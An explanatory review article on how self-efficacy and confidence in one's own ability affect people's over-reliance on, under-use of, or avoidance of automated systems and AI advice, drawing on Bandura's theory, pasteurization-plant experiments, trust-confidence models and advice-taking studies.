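# Self-efficacy and the over-reliance on or avoidance of automated systems

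## What are self-efficacy, over-reliance and avoidance?

Self-efficacy is a person's belief that they can carry out the actions a particular task requires. Psychologists first used the idea to explain how people overcome phobias. Researchers who study how people work with machines later borrowed it, often under the name "self-confidence", because people who can either do a task themselves or hand it to an automated system often make the wrong choice. Over-reliance means leaving the task to the system when the person's own judgement or control would have done better. Under-reliance means not relying on the system when it would have done better. Avoidance means declining to use the system at all, whether or not it performs well. These systems range from autopilots and factory controllers to programs that give advice.

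Whether a driver uses a car's self-parking system depends on at least two beliefs: "I can do this" and "the car can do this". Korosec (2015), in *Self-parking tech vs. drivers*, reported that some 80% of American drivers told AAA, the motoring organisation, that they were confident in their own parallel parking, but only one in four would trust a car to do it. At least 55% of drivers were therefore confident in their own parking and unwilling to trust the system, though the figures do not show that the first belief caused the second.

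AAA then tested self-parking systems in five cars. With the systems on, drivers struck the kerb 81% less often, finished 10% faster and needed 47% fewer manoeuvres than when they parked by hand with a reversing camera. *Self-Parking Technology*, AAA's report, notes that only four drivers took part, on a closed course, so the percentages are less exact than they look. Some systems also stopped as little as half an inch from the kerb, where AAA recommends six to eight inches, which gave drivers with expensive wheels a reason to avoid using them. Consumers also seem to want control. Korosec cites a J.D. Power survey in which 39% of consumers did not want automatic parking in their next car, while 82% said they would like parking assistance that left them in manual control.

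### Bandura's theory

The theory of self-efficacy, the belief that "I can do this", comes from Albert Bandura, a psychologist at Stanford University. When he published *Self-efficacy* (Bandura, 1977), psychologists were increasingly explaining behaviour by what people think, yet the most effective treatments for fear had patients do things rather than think or talk about them. Bandura proposed that all the treatments work by changing this belief, and that successful action changes it most.

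Self-efficacy is "the conviction that one can successfully execute the behavior required" to produce some outcome. It affects which situations people choose, since they avoid those they think exceed their abilities and enter those they think they can handle. It also affects how hard they try once they have started and how long they keep going when things go badly. Avoidance can therefore sustain itself, because people who give up early on a frightening but safe activity miss the chance to learn that they can manage it, and so stay afraid.

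Bandura argued that self-efficacy is a major determinant of what people choose to do and how much effort they make, provided they have the necessary skill and incentive. People who lack the skill will fail however confident they are, and people leave undone many things they could certainly do because they have no incentive to do them. Some later accounts go further. In a chapter on the theory, Maddux states its basic premise as the view that self-efficacy beliefs are the most important determinants of choice and perseverance. Bandura's more modest claim is safer to apply to automation, where skill, incentives and the quality of the machine vary from case to case.

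Self-efficacy varies in magnitude, strength and generality. Magnitude, or level, is the difficulty of the tasks a person feels able to do. A driver may feel able to park in a long gap on a quiet street but not in a short one on a hill. Strength is how well the belief survives bad experiences. A driver with a weak belief loses it after scraping a bumper once or twice. Generality is how far the belief extends to other tasks, for instance from parking one's own car to parking a hired van.

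People draw the belief from four sources, which Bandura did not think equally good:

- Their own performance is the most dependable. Successes raise self-efficacy and repeated failures lower it, especially early on. After a long run of success an occasional failure does little harm.
- Watching other people is a weaker source, because the observer has to infer from someone else's ability to their own. People with phobias gain more from seeing someone struggle and succeed than from seeing an expert do it with ease.
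- Persuasion is easy to supply and easily undone by events. Telling people that they are capable, without arranging conditions in which they can succeed, is likely to end in failures that leave them less confident than before.
- Bodily state matters because people read a racing heart or tense muscles as a sign that they are not coping.

How this information affects self-efficacy depends on how people interpret it. People may attribute a success to ability, great effort or outside help, and the success raises their self-efficacy most when they credit their own skill. Bandura noted that the more help people have had, the more likely they are to credit the help.

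Bandura reported a direct test with adults whose fear of snakes affected their daily lives. A therapist helped one group handle a boa constrictor in steps, up to letting it crawl freely in their laps. A second group only watched the therapist do these things for the same length of time, and a third received no treatment. Before the final test, all participants privately marked which of 18 tasks, ranked by threat, they thought they could do, and rated how certain they were of each on a 100-point scale. The test used another boa and a corn snake, which looked quite different from the boas.

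Handling the snake raised self-efficacy more than watching did, and watching raised it more than no treatment. Self-efficacy predicted what people did next in both treatment groups, with a correlation of .83 after handling and .84 after watching, where 1 would be a perfect match. People correctly judged whether they could do each task 89% of the time after handling and 86% after watching. Self-efficacy is also more than a memory of past performance. Bandura looked at people who had completed every task during treatment. Predicting that they would all do so again with the unfamiliar kind of snake was wrong in 52% of cases, while predicting it from full self-efficacy was wrong in only 24%.

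Those figures are very high for psychology, and the conditions favoured them. Everyone was physically able to do the tasks and had some reason to want to, and they rated the same tasks they were about to face. Bandura expected skill and incentive to matter more where people differ in them. The subjects also had no machine that could handle the snake for them. Where a machine is available, a person with high self-efficacy may do a task willingly and well when they should have left it to the machine.

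### How self-efficacy differs from related ideas

Bandura took most care to separate self-efficacy from outcome expectations. An outcome expectation is an estimate that some action will lead to some result, and a person can hold it firmly while doubting that they can perform the action. Doubt about one's ability and doubt about the result can both lead to inactivity, but they need different remedies. People who doubt their ability need to build competence, while people who are sure of their ability but expect nothing to come of using it need a change in their circumstances. For example, a driver who never uses the parking system may not know how to start it, in which case a lesson would help. If the driver knows exactly how to start it but expects a scraped wheel, only a better system, or better evidence about the present one, would help.

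Self-efficacy is a judgement of what one can do, whereas self-esteem is a judgement of one's worth. Drivers can know that they park badly without thinking less of themselves. Bandura objected to measuring self-efficacy as a general trait. A person's self-efficacy for public speaking, for example, varies with the subject, the format and the audience, so he wanted researchers to ask about specific performances.

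Self-confidence is harder to separate from self-efficacy, because most automation researchers measure it with one question about the task in hand. Patton (2023), in *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use*, asked 86 people to find a hostile ship among others on a screen, sometimes with an automated aid, and had them rate both their self-confidence and their self-efficacy. The ratings correlated at .89, but similar answers were to be expected because the questions were nearly the same. One asked how confident people were in their ability to "accurately identify the correct hostile ship without automation", and the other asked how certain they were that they could detect the ship and its behaviour without the aid. Patton's result is a good reason to treat a task-specific confidence rating as a measure of self-efficacy. It does not extend to broad questions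 about general confidence, which Patton recommends comparing with task-specific ones.

Neither rating measures skill. In Patton's experiment, self-confidence correlated with people's accuracy without the aid at .34 according to the results chapter, and at .20 according to the discussion. Either way, people had only a rough idea of how well they were doing.

### Manual and technology self-efficacy

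When a machine can do a task, there are two kinds of self-efficacy. Manual self-efficacy is a person's belief that they can do the task or control the system without the automation, for example, that they can park a car by hand. Technology self-efficacy is their belief that they can use the automation, in this case the parking system. Research on technology self-efficacy goes back to *Computer Self-Efficacy* (Compeau and Higgins, 1995), which surveyed Canadian managers and professionals to develop a measure of people's belief in their ability to use computers competently.

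These beliefs can have opposite effects on whether someone uses a tool. High manual self-efficacy can make the tool seem unnecessary, while high technology self-efficacy makes it seem usable. A driver who parks well and likes gadgets has reasons both to ignore a parking system and to use it. A nervous parker who is also afraid of the car's menus has the most to gain from the system but may never switch it on. Difficulty with the technology is a real obstacle, since AAA found some parking systems complicated to use. Researchers use the term technophobia for a stronger fear of technology that leads people to avoid it.

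Measures of self-efficacy do not always separate confidence in using a system from confidence in doing the task itself. TheoryHub's *Computer self efficacy*, an entry in an online guide to academic theories, gives Compeau and Higgins's definition of the term as the belief that one can perform a specific task or job using the computer. An accountant who scores high on a question based on this definition may be confident about the software, the accounting, or both. Surveys of car owners have the same problem. CarExpert's *Australian drivers reluctant to trust new car safety tech study finds* describes an Australian survey in which only 22% of respondents had used assisted parking. Tom Hatch of the car-servicing company mycar attributed the low use to "confidence and understanding" rather than to what the technology can do. Hatch may be right, but a usage figure cannot show which kind of confidence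 is missing, or how many of the cars had the feature.

The two beliefs sometimes go together in practice. The AAA Foundation's *Mapping comprehension of ADAS across different road users* grouped road users partly by their confidence in driver assistance systems such as adaptive cruise control and lane keeping. The confident groups were also more confident in their own driving, trusted the systems more and reported using them more often. If manual self-efficacy simply led people to avoid automation, the confident drivers should have used it less. Some people may be confident about most things to do with cars. More of the confident drivers also owned a car with the systems, so experience could explain part of the pattern. A question about confidence needs to specify what the confidence is in, or the opposing effects may cancel out in the answers.

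### Trust, reliance, misuse and disuse

The driver's other belief, "it can do this", underlies trust. *Trust in automation*, a 2004 review by Lee and See, defines trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent (a person or a machine) will help someone reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they are vulnerable. The definition includes uncertainty and vulnerability because people don't need trust when the result is certain or nothing is at stake.

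Lee and See insist that trust is an attitude and reliance a behaviour. They adapt a standard sequence from social psychology in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions and intentions lead to action. Trust comes early in that sequence and reliance at the end, and other things can intervene. Operators who trust an automated system and mean to use it may have no time to engage it, or may find that setting it up takes more effort than it saves. Their confidence in doing the job by hand also affects what they do. This is why a questionnaire about trust is a poor substitute for watching what people do. In Patton's review of earlier studies the correlation between trust and behaviour averaged only .11. (Patton calls the behaviour "dependence", and keeps "reliance" for the narrower case of accepting that all is well when an alarm stays silent. Most authors use "reliance" for both.)

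The usual names for the two ways of getting reliance wrong, misuse and disuse, come from a 1997 review by Parasuraman and Riley of the evidence on how people use automation. They define use as operators voluntarily switching automation on or off. Misuse is over-reliance, which can lead people to miss failures or make biased decisions. Disuse is neglecting or underusing automation. A fourth term, abuse, refers to designers and managers automating a job without regard to the effect on the people doing it.

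Lee and See give an example of over-reliance and one of avoidance. When the navigation system of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* malfunctioned, the crew let the ship drift off course for 24 hours until it ran aground. In some paper mills, operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of their benefit. Self-efficacy need not be the cause of either error. Parasuraman and Riley trace much disuse to alarms that go off falsely, and a person who ignores such an alarm may judge their own ability accurately.

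Following an aid's wrong answer is over-reliance only if the person had some way of doing better. Suppose a person working alone is right 70% of the time, an aid is right 90% of the time, and the person cannot tell which of the aid's answers are wrong. The person does best by following the aid every time, even though this means being wrong in one case out of ten.

Experimenters do not always meet that standard. *A Framework of Automation Use* (Dzindolet, Beck and colleagues, 2001), a report for the US Army Research Laboratory, describes experiments in which students looked at photographs of terrain for three-quarters of a second each and decided whether a camouflaged soldier was there. In one experiment, the students saw an automated detector's decision before answering. The researchers measured misuse as the chance that a student was wrong when the detector was wrong (.27), and disuse as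 the chance that a student was wrong when the detector was right (.13). They concluded that misuse was the more common error. But the misuse figure includes photographs that the students would have misjudged without any aid, so it does not measure the detector's influence alone.

To rely on automation well, people need calibration, which Lee and See define as the match between a person's trust and what the automation can do. Overtrust is trust that exceeds the system's abilities, and distrust is trust that falls short of them. A person can be well calibrated about the machine but badly calibrated about their own ability. A driver who knows exactly how good the parking system is will still underuse it if they think they park better than they do. Dzindolet and colleagues propose that people compare how reliable they think the aid is with how reliable they think they are themselves, and use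 the aid if they judge it more reliable. Other researchers measure this comparison as the trust-confidence difference, which is a person's rated trust in the automation minus their rated confidence in doing the task manually.

In another set of their experiments, the students gave their own answer before seeing the detector's. After 200 photographs, they could earn cafeteria coupons for correct decisions on ten randomly chosen trials, and had to choose whether their own decisions or the detector's would count. Among students who had learned that the detector had done far better than they had, 81% still chose their own decisions. Asked for their reasons in one of these experiments, nearly a quarter of the participants said they trusted the aid less than themselves. About one in six of those with an automated aid said they felt a moral obligation to rely on themselves, a reason unrelated to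 accuracy.

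## Does confidence in manual control decide whether operators use automation?

Operators who can switch an automatic controller on and off tend to use it when they trust it more than they trust themselves to do the job by hand, and tend to work by hand when they trust themselves more. John Lee and Neville Moray found this pattern at the University of Illinois in the early 1990s, and most later work on self-confidence and automation builds on it. Later experiments have mostly found an effect in the same direction, but its size is less clear, as is whether it holds for systems that are always on.

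### The pasteurization plant

Lee and Moray's participants ran a simulated juice pasteurization plant with two pumps and a heater, each of which they could set to automatic or manual control. *Extending the Decision Field Theory to Model Operators' Reliance on Automation* (Gao and Lee, 2006) describes a later version, in which one pump fed in the raw juice and the other supplied steam. Operators had to produce as much juice as they could without burning it or having to send it through again. The simulation used realistic equations for heat, with time lags and feedback loops, so a change in one setting took a while to affect the rest of the plant. Lee and See call this kind of simulation a microworld, because it keeps the essentials of a real system and leaves out complications that would spoil a controlled experiment.

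*Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (Yang, Schemanske and Searle, 2021) summarises the first study, which Lee and Moray published in 1992. Participants completed 10 training trials and 50 experimental trials over three days, and rated their trust on a ten-point scale after each trial. On trials 26 and 40, a pump failed to respond accurately. Trust rose slightly while the pump worked and fell sharply after each fault. Lee and Moray modelled trust on each trial as a function of trust on the previous trial, the plant's output and whether a pump had failed.

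Lee's doctoral thesis, *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation* (1992), reports a series of experiments with the plant. In the first, a fault affected trust over several trials, whether the fault was brief or continuous. In the second, a model combining trust and self-confidence described how operators divided the work between themselves and the controllers. The third repeated the second with different faults, and the same kind of model again described the operators' behavior. Lee and Moray published the work on self-confidence in 1994 under the same title as the thesis.

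Comparing operators' trust in automation with their self-confidence explains, as trust alone cannot, why they sometimes used controllers they had little reason to trust. *Understanding Is Key*, an article about trust in a real-world automation system, notes that participants in the pasteurization studies turned to the automation when they could not manage the plant by hand, for instance during faults. The automation was unreliable, but the operators did even worse without it. For example, an operator who rates the controller at 3 out of 10 and their own control at 2 would have a reason to leave it on.

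### The time-series model

Lee described the operators' choices with a time-series model, which uses earlier values of something to predict the next one. It predicts how much an operator uses a controller on a given trial, and in simplified form it looks like this:

use(t) = a × use(t − 1) + b × [trust(t) − confidence(t)] + bias + error(t)

- **Past use.** use(t) is the share of trial t that the operator spends under automatic control, and use(t − 1) is the share on the trial before. The number a sets how strongly operators carry on as they were.
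- **Trust-confidence difference.** A positive difference pushes use up and a negative one pushes it down. The number b sets how hard it pushes.
- **Individual bias.** This is an operator's standing lean towards automatic or manual control, which does not change from trial to trial. In Lee's third experiment, the biases corresponded to the operators' general attitudes towards automation.
- **Error.** This is whatever the other terms leave unexplained.

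The full model explained between 60.9% and 86.5% of the variation in how much operators used the controllers. That is a close fit for human behaviour, but the figures do not show how much trust and self-confidence explain, because the model also includes past use and individual bias, which can account for much of the variation. If an operator leaves the heater on automatic for fifty trials in a row, past use predicts the fifty-first very well, regardless of the operator's trust or self-confidence.

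In a hypothetical example, an operator rates trust and confidence out of 10, a is 0.6, b is 5 percentage points of use per rating point, and the operator's bias is 25 percentage points. The operator has been leaving a pump on automatic all the time when the pump develops a lasting fault.

| Trial | Trust | Confidence | Difference | Predicted automatic control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the fault | 8 | 5 | +3 | 100% |
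| 1st with the fault | 6 | 5 | +1 | 90% |
| 2nd | 4 | 5 | −1 | 74% |
| 3rd | 3 | 5 | −2 | 59% |
| 4th | 3 | 6 | −3 | 46% |
| 5th | 3 | 6 | −3 | 37% |

On the second trial with the fault, for example, predicted use is 0.6 × 90 − 5 + 25, or 74%. The difference has just turned negative, so an operator who only compared the two ratings would now switch to manual control, but predicted use does not fall below 50% until the fourth trial. Part of the delay comes from trust, which takes several trials to reach its lowest point. The rest comes from past use, since each trial carries over 60% of the use on the trial before.

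The operator's bias prolongs the delay. If trust and confidence were equal, this operator would settle at 62.5% automatic control, while another with the same ratings but a bias of 10 would settle at 25%. The second operator would use the pump's automatic control 62.5% of the time before the fault and 36.5% on the second trial with the fault, when the difference between trust and confidence changes sign.

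If the operator really can run the pump better by hand, using the automatic controller in the trials before switching to manual control is over-reliance. The same slowness to switch leads to under-reliance after a repair, because the operator keeps working by hand for a while after the controller has become the better choice.

### Why operators switch late and all at once

Real operators seldom used a controller for only part of a trial, so the percentages in the middle rows of the table are better read as the chance that an operator is using automatic control. Gao and Lee report that an S-shaped curve fits the relation between the difference and the use of automatic control better than a straight line does. A small change in the difference has a large effect on what people do when the difference is near zero, and almost no effect when it is far from zero.

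Gao and Lee built a model of the decision itself and fitted such a curve to the behaviour of their simulated operators:

use = 100 / (1 + e^(−5.13 × (difference + 0.09)))

Trust and confidence in this model run roughly from 0 to 1. When the two are equal, the formula gives 61% automatic control, because the researchers built in the slight preference for automation that real operators showed. The figure rises to 95% when trust is 0.5 higher than confidence and falls to 11% when it is 0.5 lower.

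Their model has two sources of delay. Trust moves only part of the way towards what the operator currently believes about the automation:

trust(n) = (1 − s) × trust(n − 1) + s × belief(n) + noise

Self-confidence follows the same equation, with the operator's belief about their own control replacing the belief about the automation. Gao and Lee set s at 0.5, a value that had fitted Lee and Moray's earlier data, so trust closes half of the remaining gap at each step. The second source is a threshold. An operator who is using the automation gives it up only when confidence exceeds trust by a set margin, and returns to it only when trust exceeds confidence by the same margin. Unlike real operators, Gao and Lee's simulated operators kept switching back and forth within a trial when the threshold was removed, and never changed their first choice when it was very high.

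They compared the model with records of 24 people who had run Pasteurizer II, the later version of the plant, and it accounted for 74% to 79% of the variance in automation use across four conditions. They had chosen some of the model's settings to fit those same records, so the result is weaker evidence than a correct prediction of new data would be.

In Gao and Lee's simulations, operators returned more readily to automation that had recovered from a fault if they could see how well it was working without relying on it. Air traffic controllers, for example, can see how well a radar is working without acting on what it shows. But people can judge a photocopier's automatic sorter only by using it. With this second kind of automation, operators who had switched to manual control had no way to learn that it had improved. This resembles the self-sustaining avoidance that Bandura described in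 people with phobias.

Gao and Lee treat self-confidence as a state that changes from moment to moment and call self-efficacy "an enduring personality trait", which is close to the opposite of what Bandura meant by self-efficacy. What they call self-confidence is manual self-efficacy in his sense.

### Tests with other tasks

Research on automation that people can turn on and off has been sparse since the 1990s. Patton reviews the existing work, including a 1995 study by Victor Riley and a 2003 study by de Vries and colleagues. Riley found that people's self-rated confidence influenced their use of automation but was not an accurate measure of their competence. People who performed worse manually did not use the automation more. Patton points out that Riley varied many factors at once, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of any one.

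De Vries and colleagues let people choose whether to plan routes by hand or with an aid. As in the pasteurization plant, people used the aid more when they trusted it more than they trusted themselves, and its reliability also increased use. Again, those who planned badly by hand were no more likely to use it. Both studies suggest that people's opinion of their own ability affects whether they use automation, while their actual ability has little effect.

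Patton's first experiment tested the comparison with far more people than Lee and Moray had. Of 155 students, 150 provided usable data. They ran a simulated warehouse in which a truck filled with packages over 19 to 29 seconds, and they then had three seconds to click a button to dispatch it. Meanwhile, they matched package codes on the other half of the screen. An automated aid signaled a full truck by showing the word "DISPATCH" over it in large red letters, but never dispatched trucks itself. The aid was about 86% reliable. In each set of 15 trucks, it missed one full truck and gave one false alarm.

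Each participant worked once with the aid and once without it, then chose whether to have it for the next block of trials. They did this twice, at two levels of difficulty. After each block that followed a choice, they rated their trust in the aid, using four questions from Lee and Moray, and their confidence in dispatching trucks without it.

Patton compared people who never chose the aid, those who chose it once, and those who chose it both times. Those who never chose it trusted it less than the others did, but trust did not differ between those who chose it once and those who chose it twice. Self-confidence was highest among people who never chose the aid, lower among those who chose it once, and lowest among those who chose it twice. Self-confidence minus trust followed the same order and was by far the largest among people who never chose the aid.

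This supports the idea that the difference between trust and confidence matters, but not that people switch when it reaches zero. Students' confidence averaged about 6.4 out of 10, higher than their average trust of about 5.4, yet they turned the aid on in 55% to 60% of their choices. One likely reason is that the aid only gave a reminder, and students could still dispatch the truck whenever they thought best. The two scores also came from different questions, so a point of trust may not be equivalent to a point of confidence.

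Another limitation is that Patton's students rated their ability after working through the block they had chosen. Students who had just worked without the aid might have rated themselves higher to justify their choice, or because the practice had made them feel more capable. Patton did not experimentally change anyone's confidence, so the results show that confidence and use are related, but not which affects the other.

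The pattern may also be particular to machines. Lee and See describe a pasteurization experiment by Lewandowsky and colleagues in which some operators could hand a pump to an automatic controller and others to what they believed was another person, though the same controller ran the pump in both cases. Trust predicted handing over to the machine better than it predicted handing over to the supposed person. With the supposed person, operators were more likely to hand over the pump if they thought others would see them as untrustworthy. Lewandowsky and colleagues suggest that people feel they share responsibility with a human partner but keep all of it when the partner is a machine.

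### The effect of doing the task by hand first

If confidence in manual control affects the use of automation, then practicing a task by hand before using the automation should affect it too. Patton cites two earlier findings that suggest opposite effects. Moray and colleagues found in 2000 that operators were more self-confident if they had done the task by hand first, which should make them use the automation less. De Vries and colleagues found that the trust-confidence difference was lower among people who had started with the automation, so starting by hand should make people use it more.

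Students who started by hand chose the aid more often than those who started with it. Patton had expected the opposite, because the aid would be familiar to those who started with it. The effect was only just statistically significant (p = .04), so it needs repeating. Trust and confidence do not explain it, since confidence exceeded trust by almost the same amount in both groups (1.00 and 1.03 points). Patton suggests that people who have already struggled with a task see more clearly how an aid helps them. If so, the order of practice can change reliance without changing either rating in Lee's model.

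### Small samples and a weak correlation

The early experiments had few participants. Patton's review lists 18 people for Lee and Moray's 1992 study and six for each of two experiments that Muir and Moray published in 1996. Each person did many trials, which helps describe how one operator's behaviour changes over time but is much weaker evidence that other operators would behave the same way. Trust and use correlated at .71 in one of Muir and Moray's experiments and at −.16 in the other. With six people, a correlation of .71 is compatible with a true value from about −.2 to .97.

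Lee and See note that as automation gets better or worse, trust changes substantially for some people and hardly at all for others. They also cite work by Riley in which pilots, who were used to automation, trusted and relied on it more than students did. In *Humans and Automation*, Parasuraman and Riley concluded that large individual differences make the use of automation difficult to predict.

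Across many studies, people who trust automation more do not rely on it much more. In a thesis, Patton collected correlations between trust and reliance from earlier studies, ranging from −.23 to .71. The thesis gives their average as .15 in the review's results, .13 in the discussion of those results and .11 elsewhere. At .15, trust accounts for about 2% of the variation in reliance. Patton and Wickens (2024), in *The relationship of trust and dependence*, call the average correlation across people "quite low". They also looked at experiments that varied the automation's reliability, and found that higher reliability raised trust ratings twice as fast as it raised reliance.

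Lee's model can still be right, because it predicts each person's choices from that person's own ratings, while the weak correlation compares reliance between more and less trusting people. Imagine one operator with trust of 8 and confidence of 9, and another with trust of 5 and confidence of 3. If each uses the automation only when trust exceeds confidence, the first works by hand and the second uses the automation, so the more trusting operator relies on it less. When confidence varies a lot between people, this rule predicts a weak correlation between trust and reliance. In Lee and Moray's 1992 study, the correlations across people were slightly negative, between −.17 and −.23, although with 18 people none can be distinguished from zero.

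On this account, reliance should be much easier to predict when self-confidence is considered along with trust. Including it barely helped in Patton's second experiment, in which people could turn on an aid for finding hostile ships. Trust alone correlated with use of the aid at .25, and trust minus self-confidence correlated at .27. The warehouse experiment gave good evidence for including self-confidence. A statistic for how clearly a rating separated the three groups of users was 8.0 for trust, 13.9 for self-confidence and 19.3 for the difference between them.

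### Systems that are always on

Many systems give advice without being asked. Wiczorek and Meyer (2019), in *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation*, used an alarm of this kind to test whether people's reliance on a system depends on how their trust in it compares with their confidence in themselves. Participants had to detect signals with the help of an alarm that was either better or worse at the task than they were, and some received feedback. If this comparison governs reliance, people who underuse a good alarm must be overconfident, trust the alarm too little, or both. Feedback should then increase their reliance by correcting either belief.

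In this experiment, reliance was related to trust but not to self-confidence. Patton's review reports a correlation of .31 between trust and relying on the alarm's silence, among 80 people. Trust was not significantly related to responding to the alarm when it sounded. A strict reading of the rule implies that people whose confidence exceeded their trust would ignore the alarm and work entirely by hand, but they did not.

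Patton attributes this to individual differences and does not think it disproves the rule. The type of choice may also matter. Operators in the pasteurization plant had to decide whether they or the controller would run the pump, and those who ran it themselves had no further use for the controller. People see or hear an alarm without having to make such a decision, so they can let it influence them when they are unsure and trust their own eyes when they are sure. A single rating of confidence in the whole task may be too coarse to predict when they will follow the alarm.

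### Problems with subtracting confidence from trust

The trust-confidence difference also has statistical weaknesses. A one-point rise in trust changes the difference by as much as a one-point fall in confidence, even though their effects on use may not be equal. If use depended on trust alone, it would still correlate with the difference, because trust is used to calculate it. To find out whether both ratings matter, researchers need to include them as separate predictors and estimate a weight for each.

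The difference between two ratings can be noisier than either rating. Suppose 80% of the variation in each rating is real and the rest is measurement error, and that the two ratings vary equally and correlate at .5. Subtracting one from the other removes much of the real variation they share but none of the error, so only (.8 − .5) / (1 − .5), or 60%, of the variation in the difference is real. This tends to hide a true relationship, and may be one reason some of the correlations are so weak.

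Subtraction also discards the level of the ratings. An operator who rates both trust and self-confidence at 8 has the same difference of zero as one who rates both at 2, but only the first has confidence in either option. Lee and See cite a driving study in which low trust in automated hazard signs, combined with low self-confidence, put drivers in a double bind and increased their workload. A difference near zero could describe those drivers or people who would be comfortable either way.

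Ratings of trust and self-confidence may not be independent either. Yang and colleagues asked 75 people to pick out pictures they had seen before, first alone and then with a recommendation from an automated aid. Participants rated their trust in the aid after each of 40 trials. A correct recommendation raised trust more when the person had first answered wrongly. An incorrect one lowered trust slightly more when the person had first answered correctly, though this effect was marginal. Trust in the aid therefore already reflected some comparison with the person's own performance, so subtracting a confidence rating from it may count that performance twice.

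### The failed replication

One of the classic pasteurization studies has failed to replicate, though this does not bear directly on self-confidence. Muir and Moray (1996) reported that operators' trust depended first on faith in the machine, then on its dependability and finally on its predictability. Lee, Yamani and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting human-machine trust*, followed the same procedure with undergraduates and found that dependability was the best predictor of trust throughout. FORRT's atlas of replications records the attempt as failed in its entry *Trust in automation. Part II*.

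The failure concerns how trust develops. Lee and colleagues did not test whether operators weigh trust against confidence in their own control. A more relevant result is that their participants used automatic control more often than manual control, unlike Muir and Moray's operators, who did the same task. The balance between manual and automatic control in the early experiments may therefore be a poor guide to how other people would divide the work.

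## Does confidence in one's own answer reduce reliance on AI advice?

People who are confident in their own answer are usually less willing to replace it with an AI's. Their confidence seems to matter most when they decide whether to ask for advice or whether to give up an answer they have already reached, and much less when they decide how closely to follow advice they asked for. Nearly all the evidence is correlational. People are also often right to keep an answer they are confident in.

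Someone who receives advice from an AI still makes the final decision, unlike an operator who hands a pump over to a controller. They often have an answer before the AI's arrives, and can then keep their own, take the AI's or settle on something else. Their confidence in that particular answer therefore matters as well as their confidence in their general ability. The two can differ, as when a strong chess player is unsure of a particular move.

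*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies of reliance on AI, and in 20 of them people answered before they saw the advice. This design shows whether the advice changed anyone's mind, but it may make people harder to persuade. In *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, people who had answered first felt surer when they rejected wrong advice, compared with when they made mistakes, but no surer when they correctly switched to the AI's answer. Outside the laboratory, many people see an AI's answer before forming their own, and they may follow it more readily.

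### How to measure advice-taking

Researchers use several measures of reliance on advice, and the choice affects what a study can show.

| Measure | Calculation | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement | Share of final answers that match the AI's | Whether the person would have given that answer anyway |
| Adoption when the two disagree | Share of the AI's differing answers that the person takes | Whether taking them was right |
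| Weight of advice | (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate) | Whether the change helped; it also has no value if the first estimate equals the advice |
| Text similarity | Resemblance between the person's final text and the AI's, from 0 to 1 | Whether the person checked what they copied, or had the same ideas independently |
| Relative AI reliance | Share of cases in which the person switches to the AI's answer, when they were wrong and it was right | Cases in which the two agreed |
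| Relative self-reliance | Share of cases in which the person keeps their answer, when they were right and the AI was wrong | Cases in which the two agreed |

Weight of advice suits numerical estimates. If an analyst gives a company a credit score of 60, sees that the AI recommends 80, and settles on 65, the analyst has moved 5 of the 20 points towards the AI's score, a weight of 0.25. *The Confidence Equation*, in the Journal of Management Studies, summarises six studies of credit ratings in which most people ended up between their own first estimate and the AI's. Those who moved further towards the AI made smaller errors. An average weight can be misleading, though, because 0.5 could mean that everyone moved halfway or that half the people accepted the advice entirely and the rest ignored it.

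Only the last two measures in the table distinguish good reliance from bad, and both require a known correct answer. Generative AI often responds to requests that have no single correct answer, such as a request for a dinner party plan. Raees and Papangelis note that researchers have hardly explored how to measure appropriate reliance on generative AI.

### Is self-confidence more important than confidence in the AI?

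Chong, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Human confidence in artificial intelligence and in themselves*, concluded that people's decisions to accept or reject an AI's suggestions depend on their confidence in themselves, not their confidence in the AI. They describe their procedure in a later article, *Data on human decision, feedback, and confidence* (2023). A hundred people who knew the rules of chess each tried 30 puzzles. For each one, they chose a move, saw the AI's suggestion and made a final choice. After learning whether their final move was advantageous, they rated how good they and the AI were at making good moves. For half the participants, the AI gave good suggestions 80% of the time in the first 20 puzzles and 20% of the time in the last ten. The other half had the poor AI first.

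Chong and colleagues also found that people often blamed themselves for the AI's failures and kept relying on it. A player might accept a bad suggestion, learn that the move was bad, lose confidence in their own chess, and become more likely to accept the next suggestion. Players could easily make this mistake because the feedback covered only their final move, so those who gave up a good move for a bad one never learned that their own had been better. The ratings also concerned chess ability in general, so they do not show how sure players were of a particular move.

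In a later study, *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI*, Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch (2025) found that confidence in oneself and confidence in AI both matter. They asked 200 people in the United States to plan four events: a staff retreat, a recruitment event, a camping trip and a dinner party. Before each one, participants rated their confidence in planning it and their confidence in generative AI's help, on scales from 1 to 7. They could then write a plan alone or click a button to see one from GPT-4. Everyone who clicked saw the same plan for that event, so skill at writing prompts made no difference.

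Participants asked for advice on 81% of events. Those with more confidence in themselves were less likely to ask, and those with more confidence in the AI were more likely to. In the researchers' model, a rise of one standard deviation in self-confidence multiplied the odds of asking by about 0.19 (coefficient −1.68), and a rise of one standard deviation in confidence in the AI multiplied them by about 5.2 (coefficient 1.64).

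These effects are large. For a person with an 81% chance of asking, the predicted chance would fall to about 44% if their self-confidence were one standard deviation higher, or rise to about 96% if their confidence in the AI were one standard deviation higher instead. The model accounts for differences in how readily people ask, so a simple comparison of more and less confident participants would show a smaller gap.

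Among people who asked for the AI's advice, confidence made little practical difference to how closely they followed it. Colombatto and colleagues measured how similar each final plan was to the AI's, on a scale from 0 to 1. Similarity was 0.03 lower for each standard deviation increase in self-confidence and 0.02 higher for each standard deviation increase in confidence in the AI. Both effects were statistically significant, but over half of the plans written with advice scored above 0.8, so most people who asked stayed close to the advice. Many of the most self-confident people had not asked, so this comparison excludes them.

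It is hard to say whether the people who declined advice were wrong to. Their plans covered only 27% of the steps in a model answer, compared with 55% for plans written with advice. But GPT-4 both supplied the advice and scored the plans, so the scoring may have favoured plans like its own. The researchers had also removed one important step from each AI plan without telling anyone. That step appeared in 30% of the plans written without advice but in only 15% of those written with it.

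Colombatto and colleagues suggest that their results differ from Chong's because the tasks differed. The chess AI gave a move without any reasoning, so people had little basis for judging its quality, while the plans contained much more to judge. Another possible reason is that planners had to decide whether to ask for advice before seeing any for that event, so they had to rely mostly on their general opinion of the AI, whereas chess players could examine the suggested move.

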